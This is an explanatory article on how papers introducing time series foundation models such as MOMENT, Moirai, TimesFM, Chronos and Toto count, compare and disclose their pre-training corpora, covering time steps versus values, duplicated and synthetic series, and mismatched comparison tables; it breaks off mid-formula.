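# How the training data of foundation models is counted, dated and disclosed

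## What a comparison table says about training data

A foundation model is a machine learning model trained once on broad data and then applied or adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Researchers call the first round of training pre-training and the data used in it the pre-training corpus. Papers that introduce a new foundation model often compare it with earlier ones in a table. Some rows may show the size of the corpus, the number of separate items in it, whether outsiders can obtain it, and a release date.

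The practice is easiest to see in time series forecasting. *A Survey of Time Series Foundation Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a time series as a sequence of data points recorded at successive intervals. Examples include prices, electricity load, heart traces and industrial sensor readings. Developers train a time series foundation model on many such series, usually to forecast series that were not in the training data.

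### Time steps, variates and values

Suppose a greenhouse has three sensors, for temperature, humidity and light, and each takes a reading every hour for a day. A time step is one moment of recording, however many quantities the sensors record, so the day has 24 time steps. The three quantities are the variates of the series, which many papers call channels. A value is the reading of one variate at one time step, so the day yields 24 × 3 = 72 values. This series is multivariate because it has more than one variate, while a series with only one is univariate. A multivariate series can be written as a grid of numbers with N rows, one for each variate, and T columns, one for each time step. Here N is 3 and T is 24.

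Models handle the rows of that grid in two ways. Channel mixing combines the variates and processes them together. Channel independence processes each variate separately with the same parameters, so the greenhouse day becomes three univariate series of 24 values each. As Ye and colleagues point out, channel independence easily handles series with different numbers of variates, and developers who pre-train on mixed collections have widely adopted it.

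### Pre-training and zero-shot evaluation

Forecasters traditionally fitted a separate model to each time series. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) attributes much of the field's later progress to global models, which learn from a large collection of series at once. In early work, researchers trained a model on series with one sampling frequency, such as monthly, and found that it could forecast unfamiliar series of the same frequency. Developers of foundation models later trained on series with different frequencies and subjects.

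Pre-training of this sort needs no human labels, because the right answers are already in the series. *MOMENT* (Goswami, Szafer and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a family of models of the same name. Each input is a single variate, 512 time steps long, which the training program cuts into 64 patches of eight steps. The program replaces a random 30% of the patches with a placeholder, and the model has to reconstruct the series. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the reconstruction and the true values in the hidden patches. The program samples longer series and pads shorter ones with zeros at the front, so one variate of the greenhouse day would fill three patches, with 61 patches of padding before it. Other developers train the model to predict the next stretch of a series from the stretches before it.

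Zero-shot evaluation means testing a model on data outside its training set, without further training. The term comes from language models, where it usually refers to a new kind of task. It has a narrower sense in forecasting. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that the task stays the same but the series, its subject, its frequency or how far ahead the model has to forecast can differ. They count 22 time series foundation models at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026 and name MOMENT as the notable exception to the zero-shot pattern, because its output layer needs some further training on each task.

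### MOMENT's table of rival models

Image researchers have had ImageNet as a common corpus, and language researchers have had C4 and later FineWeb. Time series research had no equivalent when the first foundation models appeared. Public datasets were small and scattered, and most were made for a single task. Goswami and colleagues therefore compiled their own corpus, the Time Series Pile, from four public repositories. These contributed nine datasets for long-range forecasting, 58 for short-range forecasting, 159 for classification and 1,980 series for anomaly detection. Other teams chose different data, so readers who wanted to compare the models had to find out what each team had gathered.

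A table in an appendix to the MOMENT paper compares MOMENT with eight contemporaries: Salesforce's Moirai, Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, IBM's TinyTimeMixers, Timer from Tsinghua University, TimeGPT-1 from the forecasting company Nixtla, TOTEM from the California Institute of Technology, and Lag-Llama from a group of university and industry researchers. Most rows describe the models themselves, including their architectures, sizes and training objectives. Four rows concern data, and their entries follow, with B for billion, M for million and K for thousand.

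| Model | Total observations | Number of time series | Public | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 1.13B++ | 13M | yes | May 2024 |
| Moirai | 27.65B | 4M | yes | February 2024 |
| Lag-Llama | 0.36B | 11K | yes | February 2024 |
| Chronos | 84B | 11M | yes | March 2024 |
| Timer | 28B | 7.4M | yes | June 2024 |
| TimesFM | 100B | ? | no | – |
| TimeGPT-1 | 100B | ? | no | – |
| TinyTimeMixers | 244M | N/A | yes | April 2024 |
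| TOTEM | N/A | N/A | yes | February 2024 |

Goswami and colleagues revised the table in October 2024 to add Timer and TOTEM, and most of the models in it have since had successors. The two plus signs after MOMENT's figure mean that the Pile was still growing; a later appendix of the same paper gives its size as 1.23 billion. The totals for Moirai and Lag-Llama come from lists of datasets in those models' papers. Moirai's total is one of several in circulation. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) gives about 260 billion for Moirai's corpus and one other combined. The 11 million series for Chronos include series that its developers generated for training. The last row does not specify whether its date is that of a paper, a model or a dataset.

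The largest corpora contain about 400 times as many observations as the smallest, and MOMENT's 13 million series are more than a thousand times Lag-Llama's 11,000. The two numerical rows also rank the models differently. MOMENT is first of five by number of series but sixth of eight by observations. The number of series doesn't show how long they are. At face value, MOMENT's corpus averages fewer than 90 observations per series and Lag-Llama's more than 30,000, so MOMENT's consists mostly of short records and Lag-Llama's of long ones.

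The table has question marks for the number of series only for TimesFM and TimeGPT-1, whose data it marks as not public. Both also have a dash for the release date. TinyTimeMixers and TOTEM have N/A for the number of series, but their data is marked as public, so in principle somebody could have counted them. TimeGPT-1 has the most gaps. Its column also has question marks for model size, method of splitting the input, training objective and input length, and the only number given is 100 billion observations.

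### What readers do with such rows

A new model may beat an old one because of its architecture (the internal design of the network) or because of its training data. Readers can use a table's rows on training data as a first check on whether the two models had comparable corpora. According to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026), the models compared usually did not, yet many papers still claim an advantage in architecture. To test how well a model could perform through data and training alone, Wen and colleagues trained a deliberately ordinary transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, on a fully documented mixture of public and synthetic time series. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting test cases, its overall errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1, successors of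 three models in the MOMENT table.

Wen and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the architecture. They divided each model's error by that of a simple seasonal forecast, which repeats the values of the previous season, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. A transformer with 33 million parameters scored 0.731, and three other standard designs of similar size scored 0.745, 0.755 and 0.791. Five published models in the same comparison, some of them several times larger, scored between 0.728 and 0.798. Ordinary networks with a good training recipe can evidently perform about as well as specialised ones. But the spread among the four designs on identical data is almost as wide as the spread among the published models, so architecture remains part of the explanation. Each design had only one training run, so small gaps between them mean little.

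In further experiments by Wen and colleagues, a richer mixture of data improved accuracy more than a larger model did. The experiments changed the amount of data, its composition and its closeness to the test subjects all at once, and the team accepts that it cannot say which of these mattered. *EIDOS* (2026), on another forecasting model, also holds that training data often matters more than architecture, and it breaks down its corpus: 0.8 million series with about 83 billion time points from the Chronos collection, 2.5 million series with 23 billion from the GIFT-Eval collection, and 15.7 million synthetic series, each 4,096 steps long. The synthetic series therefore contain about 64 billion points, more than a third of the total. The corpus rows of the MOMENT table do not give enough detail to calculate such a share for any model.

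Developers also cite the size of a corpus as a merit. The abstract of *This Time is Different* (2025), the paper that introduced the model Toto, describes a corpus 4 to 10 times larger than those of leading models. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues on GIFT-Eval, Toto scored 0.750 and Moirai 2, with less than a tenth as many parameters, scored 0.728. GIFT-Eval covers many subjects, while Toto's developers designed it mainly for data from monitoring computer systems, so the result doesn't show how well Toto performs in its own field. But it is evidence against reading the row for total observations as a ranking of accuracy.

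Readers also consult training data to judge whether a test was fair. If the test series, or copies of them, were in the corpus, a good score may reflect memorization. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used to pre-train Lag-Llama and Timer and as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. The four models cannot be compared fairly on that dataset. To check for such overlap, a reader needs the names of the datasets in a corpus, and its size does not help. Of the four data rows in the MOMENT table, the one for public availability comes closest to meeting this need, since anyone can search an open corpus for the test series.

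Some recent tables report what is known about overlap between training and test data. The one in *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of forecasts for sparse events, marks every pairing of a model with a test dataset by whether the model's documentation discloses an overlap, discloses that there is none, or is insufficient to tell. Moirai-1.1 is marked as having insufficient information throughout, because its release documentation does not describe its training data. The MOMENT table has a tick for public data against the original Moirai, and a reader could easily have assumed that the tick applied to later versions too. Wen and colleagues trained a second version of their transformer on a corpus that overlaps 23 of the 97 GIFT-Eval test cases, and they put a dagger beside its results in their tables to warn that these are not zero-shot.

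People choosing a forecasting model see the same figures in catalogues. TS-Arena lists TimesFM as pre-trained on about 100 billion real-world time points, and the later Time-MoE as pre-trained on more than 300 billion across nine domains. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares forecasting models under three headings: pre-training, architecture and adaptation. It is reasonable to look for a large and varied corpus, since a hospital would want to know that its model had learned from more than road traffic and share prices. But the TS-Arena catalogue also includes TabPFN-TS, which its developers adapted from a model for tables of data, with no pre-training on time series. It would rank last by size of time series corpus, yet the catalogue credits it with the best results on GIFT-Eval among forecasts that draw on additional variables.

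To compare two cells, a reader needs to know what unit each one counts (whether the day in the greenhouse adds 24 or 72 to the total), when two series count as distinct, and whether the total includes generated series. The reader also needs to know whether each cell covers all the data the developers collected or only the data they trained the model on, and which versions of the corpus and model it describes.

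## How observations are counted

A heading such as "total observations" does not settle what the total counts. Some authors mean time steps and others mean values, and for multivariate data the two can be far apart. Suppose a corpus contains N series, where series number i has T_i time steps and d_i variates. With Σ standing for a sum over all N series, there are two ways to add up its size:

- time-step count = Σ T_i
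- value count = Σ (T_i × d_i)

For the day in the greenhouse, the time-step count is 24 and the value count is 72. Dividing a corpus's value count by its time-step count gives the average number of variates per series, weighted by series length. If every series is univariate, the two counts are equal.

### The two sizes of LOTSA

Moirai's developers trained it on the Large-scale Open Time Series Archive (LOTSA), which they compiled themselves. In *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) put LOTSA's size at 27,646,462,733 observations. They explain in an appendix that this is a sum of time steps, and that the total would be 231,082,956,489, about 8.4 times as many, if variates were included.

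Most of the difference comes from two climate datasets. The values and shares below are calculated from the sizes that Woo and colleagues list for each dataset.

| Part of LOTSA | Variates | Time steps | Share of time steps | Values | Share of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP6 (climate simulations) | 53 | 1.97B | 7% | 104.6B | 45% |
| ERA5 (reconstructed past weather) | 45 | 2.15B | 8% | 96.6B | 42% |
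| Buildings-900K (simulated energy use) | 1 | 15.70B | 57% | 15.7B | 7% |
| Everything else | mostly 1 | 7.82B | 28% | 14.2B | 6% |

A CMIP6 series in LOTSA covers one point on a global grid for one year, with 1,460 time steps six hours apart. Each step has values for 53 quantities, such as temperature and humidity at different air pressures. The series therefore adds 1,460 to LOTSA's time-step count and 77,380 to its value count. Without CMIP6 and ERA5, the value count would be only 27% above the time-step count.

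The unit also changes which subject appears to dominate LOTSA. Energy data makes up 59% of the corpus by time steps but about 7% by values, while climate data makes up 15% by time steps and 87% by values. Moirai's developers capped how often the training program could draw on any one dataset, so neither set of shares describes the data Moirai was trained on.

The larger total does not quite match its stated definition. Woo and colleagues define it using the number of target variates, the quantities that the model has to forecast. Applying that definition to their dataset tables gives 226.0 billion. Reaching 231.08 billion requires also counting past covariates, measurements that the model may use but does not forecast. The tables then reproduce the printed total to within 6,000, and rounding in the two climate rows accounts for the rest. Most of the extra 5.1 billion values come from three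 datasets on cloud computing. The 2% error hardly matters for a comparison table, but readers can find it only because the sizes of the individual datasets are available.

Later papers use both totals as the size of LOTSA, Moirai's corpus. Goswami and colleagues used the time-step count, 27.65 billion, in the MOMENT table. The figure of about 260 billion for LOTSA and one other corpus combined must rest on the value count, unless the other corpus alone has more than 230 billion. *GIFT-Eval* reports 230 billion data points for its pre-training collection, about eight times LOTSA's time-step count, even though the collection is a subset of LOTSA. *EIDOS* lists 23 billion time points for its share of the same collection, which could be a time-step count, a partial selection or both.

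Woo and colleagues used the lower count for their own dataset, LOTSA. Their comparison table lists more than 27 billion for LOTSA, 100 billion for TimeGPT-1 and more than 100 billion for TimesFM. With the value count, LOTSA's entry would have been the largest of the three.

### Which count is more useful

The number of time steps in a dataset depends on how the data is stored. Traffic, a widely used dataset, contains hourly readings from 862 road sensors. *A Decoder-Only Foundation Model for Time-Series Forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TimesFM, lists it as 862 series with 15,122,928 time points in all. Goswami and colleagues describe it as one dataset with 862 channels. Stored as a single multivariate series, it would have 17,544 time steps but the same 15,122,928 values.

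Training programs can also change how series are grouped. Moirai's training program randomly combines univariate series into multivariate ones to train the model on different numbers of variates. This reduces the number of time steps but not the number of values. The value count is also closer to what the models process. MOMENT processes each variate separately, and Moirai places all the variates of a series end to end in one sequence, so both models process every value.

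Variates recorded together often move together. Air temperature at one height is a good predictor of the temperature slightly higher up, so 53 climate variables do not contain 53 times as much information as one. Counting time steps instead of values avoids this inflation, but frequent readings inflate the time-step count in a similar way. A thermometer read every minute produces 60 times as many time steps as one read every hour, and most of the extra steps add little information. Neither count measures information, but the value count is the better default for comparing corpora because it does not change with the file format. If a paper also gives the time-step count, readers can see how much of the total comes from series with many variates.

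### TimesFM's 100, 300 and 381 billion

TimesFM reads one variate at a time and its developers count series the same way, so the two counts agree for its corpus. The published sizes still differ by a factor of almost four. In their introduction and conclusion, Das and colleagues write "O(100B)" time points, meaning on the order of 100 billion. In their data section, they write that page-view data from Wikipedia and its sister sites alone amount to roughly 300 billion time points. The exact numbers in their table of datasets add up to 381.4 billion, of which page-view data make up 374.5 billion. On a logarithmic scale, 381 billion is closer to a trillion than to 100 billion.

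The most widely repeated count for TimesFM's corpus is the roundest one, 100 billion. Goswami and colleagues and the TS-Arena catalogue both give this figure, and Woo and colleagues' table has "more than 100 billion", which is correct but imprecise. The difference between 100 billion and 381 billion is large enough to change rankings. At 100 billion, TimesFM's corpus is only slightly larger than the 84 billion of Chronos and about a third the size of Time-MoE's, which has more than 300 billion. At 381 billion, it is more than four times the size of the Chronos corpus and probably larger than Time-MoE's.

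### The same record at several resolutions

TimesFM's total includes some of the same records at different resolutions. Das and colleagues downloaded hourly page views from January 2012 to November 2023 and added them up by day, week and month. The corpus contains all four versions, so one hour of visits to a page can contribute to four values.

| Page views | Series | Time points |
|---|---|---|
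| Hourly | 5.6M | 239.1B |
| Daily | 68.4M | 115.1B |
| Weekly | 66.6M | 16.4B |
| Monthly | 63.2M | 3.8B |

The three coarser rows add 57% to the hourly one. If all four rows covered the same pages and dates, they would add only about 5%, since 24 hourly values make one daily value. The corpus has twelve times as many daily series as hourly ones, probably because Das and colleagues removed series with too many zeros and a little-visited page has many more empty hours than empty days. Most of the daily values therefore belong to pages with no hourly series in the corpus, so they don't repeat data already counted in the hourly row.

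Roughly 30 billion values, or 8% of the corpus, appear to repeat other values in summarised form. About 10 billion of these are daily values that summarise hourly ones, if every page with an hourly series also has a daily one. The other 20 billion are in the weekly and monthly rows, which are almost exactly the size they would be if they were made by adding up the daily values. The overlap is clearer in Google Trends, which records how often people search for a term, because the same 22,435 queries appear in all four rows. However, its hourly data covers only 2018 and 2019, while the rest goes back to 2007. LOTSA also contains some repetition, including 145,063 web pages whose traffic appears both by day and by week.

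The coarser versions of a series are useful as training examples. TimesFM reads at most 512 time steps at once, which is about three weeks of hourly data and too short to cover a yearly cycle. A five-year monthly series covers that cycle five times. The coarser versions add no new recordings, however, so a total that mixes them with the originals should be labeled as mixed.

### MOMENT's 1.13 and 1.23 billion

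The appendix that puts the Time Series Pile at 1.23 billion instead of 1.13 billion uses the unit "timestamps (including channels)". The phrase in brackets indicates that each channel's values are counted separately. The appendix's entries for individual datasets use the same method. For example, PEMS-SF has 440 traffic recordings, each with 963 channels and 144 time steps. Goswami and colleagues list 61,015,680 observations for it, the product of the three numbers.

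The 1.13 billion figure cannot be the time-step count of the same data. PEMS-SF has only 63,360 time steps, so counting time steps instead of values would remove 61 million observations. Doing the same for FaceDetection, which has 144 channels, would remove another 83 million. Together these exceed the gap of about 100 million between the published totals. The smaller figure also cannot cover only the training data, because Goswami and colleagues set aside about 40% of many datasets for validation and testing, and the gap is only 8%. The collection may have grown between the two counts, although both places give 13 million series. The paper contains no explanation for the difference, which could also result from an error in a single digit.

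The mismatch of units between columns is more serious. Goswami and colleagues count values for their own corpus, MOMENT's, but time steps for Moirai's. Moirai's corpus is therefore about 24 times as large as MOMENT's in their table, but nearly 190 times as large when both are counted in values.

### Missing values, padding and patches

Suppose the humidity sensor in the greenhouse fails for six hours. The day still has 24 time steps and the grid still has 72 cells, but only 66 cells contain readings. The formulas above use the length of a series, so they include the six gaps. Woo and colleagues discarded some series with too many missing values but did not subtract the gaps in those they kept. Other developers fill gaps in. For BOOM, a benchmark that accompanies Toto, the team entered zeros where a count of events was missing and drew a straight line between neighbouring readings for other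 quantities. BOOM's total of 350 million points therefore includes some filled-in values.

Corpus sizes normally leave out padding, the filler added to short series, but figures for the amount of data processed in training may include it. Padding would have made up 61% of Moirai's input, but Woo and colleagues reduced this to 0.4% by packing several short series into one input. Without packing, a count of everything the model processed would have been more than two and a half times the amount of real data.

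Most of these models also read values in patches, and each patch becomes one token, the unit in which a model takes in data. Das and colleagues call a patch the natural analogue of a token in a language model. TimesFM's patches have 32 time steps, so its 381 billion values make about 12 billion tokens. Toto's patches have 64, so its 2.36 trillion values make about 37 billion tokens. Chronos reads each value as a separate token, so its 84 billion values make 84 billion tokens, the most of the three even though it has the fewest values.

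This complicates comparisons with language models. Woo and colleagues contrast the roughly 1 billion observations in two earlier time series archives with the trillions of tokens used for language models. The difference in scale is real, but the two counts use different units. If each patch of 32 observations counted as one token, a billion observations would come to only about 31 million tokens.

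### Toto's claim to a corpus 4 to 10 times larger

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, trained Toto on about 2.36 trillion points, or 1.59 trillion excluding repeated and synthetic ones. The size claim in the abstract of the Toto paper, *This Time is Different*, refers to unique points, so the smaller number applies. The paper names four rivals and gives a multiple for each, from which readers can estimate the size Datadog assumed for each rival's training data.

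| Rival | Toto's corpus is larger by | Implied size of rival's corpus | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 1.0 | 4 times | 398B | 100B, or 381B from the table of datasets |
| Time-MoE | 5 times | 318B | more than 300B |
| Moirai | 6.5 times | 245B | 27.6B time steps, or 231B values |
| Chronos | over 10 times | under 159B | 84B |

The multiples fit only the larger published sizes for TimesFM and Moirai. The Datadog team could have reported much larger ratios: Toto's corpus is 58 times as large as Moirai's if Moirai's time-step count is used, and 16 times as large as TimesFM's if the round figure for TimesFM is used. The team also appears to count its own data in values. Its BOOM benchmark has 2,807 series of at most 16,384 time steps each, or at most 46 million time steps in total, yet the team gives its size as 350 million points.

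So the claim holds against these four rivals when values are counted. It is doubtful when time steps are counted, at least against TimesFM. The Datadog team has published no time-step total for Toto's corpus. TimesFM's total would stay at 381 billion because its series are univariate, so Toto would lose its lead if its own series averaged more than about 4.2 variates. BOOM's series average at least 7.6, and BOOM comes from the same monitoring platform as 43% of Toto's training mixture. If that percentage refers to data points and the training series have as many variates as BOOM's, the platform's roughly one trillion values would amount to at most 133 billion time steps. Toto's lead over Moirai is much safer, because it would disappear only if Toto's series averaged more than 57 variates.

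Such size differences are also a poor measure of how much data is new. Toto's corpus includes the GIFT-Eval pre-training collection and parts of the Chronos collection, so some of its size advantage over Moirai and Chronos comes from data those models also had.

### Figures labelled "source-reported"

One way to handle conflicting totals is to state where each number comes from. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025, revised November 2026) tests whether such models can predict daily stock returns, and labels its column for the volume of pre-training data "source-reported". Readers can then tell that the numbers are the developers' own, that nobody has recalculated them, and whom to ask about an odd entry.

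Labeling sizes "source-reported" does not make the entries comparable. The source-reported size of LOTSA could be 27.6 billion or 231 billion, because Woo and colleagues report both. For TimesFM, a compiler could copy 100 billion from the introduction or add up the table and get 381 billion, and either figure could fairly be called source-reported. To tell such figures apart, readers would need the unit and the exact location in the source.

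Rahimikia and colleagues count their own data in "scalar observations", a more precise term that means single numbers. If a stock has several characteristics recorded on one day, each counts separately. Their largest corpus has about 1.70 billion scalar observations, including returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years and series on company characteristics.

Their results also illustrate that the total amount of training data is a poor guide to performance when the subject matter differs. They ranked US stocks by predicted return, bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth, and measured the outcome by the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its volatility. With 512 days of history as input, the large version of Chronos, as Amazon released it, reached 2.92. A small Chronos they trained from scratch on financial data alone reached 5.42, although even their largest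 corpus is about a fiftieth the size of the one listed for Chronos. Both ratios exclude trading costs, which sharply reduced the study's results when included. Within finance, more data did help some models. The ratio for a version of TimesFM with 20 million parameters rose from 3.62 to 7.62 when they replaced US returns with global returns and company characteristics, and adding synthetic series instead of the characteristics brought comparable gains.

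## How unique series are counted

MOMENT's paper describes its corpus, the Time Series Pile, as 13 million "unique time series". About three quarters of them come from one dataset of insect sounds, and three datasets together account for 91%. The paper's appendix gives the size of each classification dataset both as the number of recordings and as the number of series after splitting every recording into its channels.

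| Dataset | Recordings | Channels | Series after splitting | Share of 13M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsectWingbeat | 50,000 | 200 | 10,000,000 | 77% |
| FaceDetection | 9,414 | 144 | 1,355,616 | 10% |
| PEMS-SF (road traffic) | 440 | 963 | 423,720 | 3% |

*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) explains that each insect recording began as one second of sound from an insect passing a sensor. The compilers converted the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency band changes over time, and made each band a channel. Splitting the channels into separate series therefore turns one second of sound from one insect into 200 series. Each has 22 time steps, slightly fewer than a variate of the greenhouse day.

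MOMENT processes every channel separately, so this is a reasonable description of its inputs. But the appendix also prints totals of unique series for five groups of datasets, and these add up to only 1.23 million, because the total for the classification group counts each recording once. (The observation totals printed beside them add up to 1.13 billion, which supports the smaller of the Pile's two published sizes.)

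Moirai's developers count a multivariate series once, however many variates it has. The MOMENT table uses that count for Moirai but counts each variate separately for MOMENT. The last two rows of the table below apply the same rule to both corpora, using the developers' own lists of datasets.

| Rule | MOMENT | Moirai |
|---|---|---|
| As printed in the MOMENT table | 13M | 4M |
| Each recording counts once | 1.2M | 4.6M |
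| Each variate counts separately | 13M | about 86M |

Moirai's corpus has more series under either rule. MOMENT's lead in the printed table comes entirely from mixing the two.

Developers also choose where a series ends in time. In LOTSA, Moirai's corpus, the climate datasets CMIP6 and ERA5 cover a global grid of 64 × 128 = 8,192 cells. Dividing each dataset's number of series by the number of cells gives 165 one-year series per cell for CMIP6 and 30 for ERA5. If each cell's years form a continuous record, the 201 billion values in the two datasets could count as 16,384 long series. Cutting those series by year gives the 1.6 million in LOTSA's tables, and splitting them further by variate would give 82.7 million.

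Counting summarised copies of the same series can also raise the total. TimesFM's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly page views make up about 204 million series, but one web page can supply four of them. The largest set has 68.4 million series, so the number of distinct pages is between those two figures.

### Blended and generated series

A program can also make new series. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) gathered about 890,000 recorded series from 28 datasets for training. They judged public time series data to be far poorer than public text in quantity and quality, and used two methods to make additional series.

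The first, TSMixup, is a form of augmentation, which means making new training examples by altering or blending recorded ones. It adapts a technique from image classification and works as follows:

1. Draw a whole number k from 1 to K, with equal chances. The Chronos team set K to 3.
2. Draw a length, and take a stretch of that length from each of k randomly chosen series.
3. Rescale the stretches so that a series with values in the millions does not swamp one with values below ten.
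4. Draw k random weights that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares.
5. Take the weighted average of the stretches at every time step.

The new series is λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ, where the x's are the rescaled stretches and the λ's are their weights. When k is 1, the only weight is 1 and the result is a rescaled excerpt from a single recorded series. With K at 3, this happens a third of the time, so about 3.3 million of the 10 million TSMixup series for Chronos are excerpts of this kind.

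The second method, KernelSynth, uses no recorded data. It relies on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. A formula called the kernel specifies how closely the values at any two moments vary together, which determines whether the curves tend to drift, fluctuate smoothly or repeat.

1. Draw a number j, and pick j kernels at random from a prepared bank, allowing repeats. The bank has linear kernels for trends, smooth kernels for local variation and periodic kernels for seasons.
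2. Join the kernels by adding or multiplying them, choosing the operation at random. Adding a linear and a periodic kernel puts a seasonal pattern on top of a trend, while multiplying them makes the size of the seasonal swings change over time.
3. Draw one curve of a fixed length from the Gaussian process with that kernel and an average of zero.

Neither method has a natural limit on the number of series it can produce. There are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose three series out of 890,000, before varying the stretches and weights. Chronos could have made a billion blends as easily as 10 million, so the number reflects a program setting rather than the amount of data recorded.

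### The mismatched figures for Chronos

The MOMENT table lists 84 billion observations and 11 million series for Chronos, but these figures describe different collections. Ansari and colleagues explain that the 84 billion observations are in the 890,000 recorded series. They trained on the 11 million series, 10 million from TSMixup and 1 million from KernelSynth.

| Pairing | Observations | Series | Implied mean length |
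|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 84B | 890,000 | about 94,000 |
| MOMENT table | 84B | 11M | about 7,600 |

A mean of 94,000 hourly readings would cover almost eleven years, while a mean of 7,600 would cover less than one. Anyone relying on the second figure would conclude that few of the recorded series were long enough to show a yearly cycle. *EIDOS* pairs the numbers correctly for its share of the Chronos collection.

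*On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), which compares designs for sequence models, contains a similar ambiguity. It lists about 30 million series from "the Chronos pretraining corpus", 2.5 million from the GIFT-Eval collection and 15 million from KernelSynth. But the Chronos team had neither 30 million recorded series nor 30 million generated ones. The paper's corpus is based on that of TiRex, another forecasting model, and the developers of Moirai 2.0 followed TiRex's recipe when they made 30 million blends from Chronos data. The 30 million series are therefore almost certainly blends, in which case programs produced about 95% of the 47.5 million series.

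Such a corpus can still train a good forecaster. Hartl and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on it, and the model's GIFT-Eval error was 0.716, where 1 matches a simple seasonal forecast. An ordinary transformer that Wen and colleagues trained on a documented mixture had a slightly higher error, 0.731. Comparison tables should include generated series in a separate column.

### Moirai 2.0's 36 million series

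*Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to separate most of these categories. The abstract reports 36 million series, and a later section breaks them down.

| Part of the corpus | Series | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval pre-training collection | 3.25M | 230B |
| Training portion of the GIFT-Eval benchmark datasets | 0.14M | not listed |
| TSMixup blends of Chronos data | 30M | 63B |
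| KernelSynth | 1M | 1.02B |
| Salesforce's own computer monitoring data | 2.15M | 1.48B |
| Total | about 36M | about 295B |

Blends make up 82% of the series but only 21% of the observations. They average 2,100 time steps, as expected from lengths drawn evenly between 128 and 4,096. The Salesforce figures imply 688 values per series, or nearly two years of daily readings, but Liu and colleagues describe the data as covering roughly one year.

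The first row also mixes two counting rules. Liu and colleagues explain that the total of 230 billion values counts each variate separately, but the 3.25 million series cannot have been counted that way. The collection is a subset of LOTSA, which has only about 30 billion values outside its two climate datasets. At least 200 billion must therefore come from climate data, and splitting that data by variate would produce more than 80 million series. Moirai 2.0 processes variates separately, and if its corpus is counted that way, it has well over 100 million series and the blends' share falls from 82% to about a quarter.

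Liu and colleagues tested the new corpus by training a model with the same architecture and objective on the GIFT-Eval collection alone and then on the full corpus. The error fell from 0.929 to 0.85. Blends were the largest addition, but the full corpus also included new synthetic series, Salesforce data and the training portions of the benchmark's datasets. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the blends.

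### Simulated buildings and climates

Programs also produced much of LOTSA, although its developers present it as an archive of public datasets. Its largest component, Buildings-900K, contains 1.79 million series of simulated energy use for about 900,000 buildings, or about two per building. The series average 8,761 hourly steps, which is about a year.

The simulated share of LOTSA is correct only if Buildings-900K and LOTSA are counted in the same unit. Dividing the number of time steps in Buildings-900K by the number of values in LOTSA would give 7% instead of 57%.

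CMIP6 also consists of simulations, in this case of the climate. Adding it gives a majority on every measure.

| Simulated part of LOTSA | Share of time steps | Share of values | Share of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings-900K | 57% | 7% | 39% |
| CMIP6 | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Both | 64% | 52% | 69% |

Simulated series differ from KernelSynth's random curves. A building simulator calculates energy use from a model of how buildings behave, so its output can include realistic responses to weather and working hours, but it also repeats the simulator's simplifications in every building. In a corpus table that separates only "real" from "synthetic" data, simulated series belong with the synthetic ones, since synthetic data usually means data produced by a program rather than recorded.

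### Datasets that arrive twice

Developers increasingly build a corpus by merging existing collections. *Time Series as Language* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained on the union of the GIFT-Eval pre-training collection and the Chronos datasets. Both the Chronos datasets and LOTSA, the parent archive of the GIFT-Eval collection, include data from the Monash repository, a public archive of forecasting datasets, so the same dataset can appear in both collections. If two collections contain A and B series and share C of them, their union has A + B − C unique series. Adding the published sizes gives A + B, which counts the shared series twice.

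The Time Series Pile's total includes two datasets twice. Its list of long-range forecasting datasets includes Electricity, with 321 channels and 8,443,584 observations, and Traffic, with 862 road sensors. Its list from the Monash repository includes hourly datasets with the same names and the same numbers of series and observations. The repetition adds 1,183 series and 23.6 million observations, about 2% of the corpus.

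Repeats are harder to recognise when the datasets have different names. Two of the Pile's classification datasets, DodgerLoopGame and DodgerLoopWeekend, each have 158 traffic series of 288 steps. Their names and sizes suggest that they cover the same days of traffic with different labels, one for whether there was a game and one for whether it was a weekend. They are separate tasks in a classification benchmark, but MOMENT's pre-training ignores the labels, so for pre-training they would be the same 158 series.

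Comparing files would not catch every repeated series. LOTSA includes LargeST, a collection of road sensor readings from California, and five smaller datasets from the same sensor network. If two of them cover the same sensor and dates but one compiler filled gaps or averaged readings, the files will differ even though the traffic was the same. A developer who reports unique series therefore needs to specify whether a match requires identical values, the same source and dates, or only a close resemblance. Leaving out repeated and synthetic points shrinks Toto's corpus by a third.

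### Distinct series and independent series

Removing every duplicate would still leave many very similar series. Neighbouring cells of a weather grid count as distinct because their readings differ, but they have the same fronts and seasons. The cells in LOTSA's climate data are 2.8125 degrees wide. That is about 310 kilometres at the equator but about 54 kilometres at a latitude of 80 degrees, where adjacent cells have even more weather in common.

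An effective number of series would estimate how many unrelated series contain as much variety as the ones in the corpus. One possible definition starts with the similarity s_ij between series i and series j. This could be their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when a series is compared with itself. For N series,

N_eff = N² / Σ s_ij²

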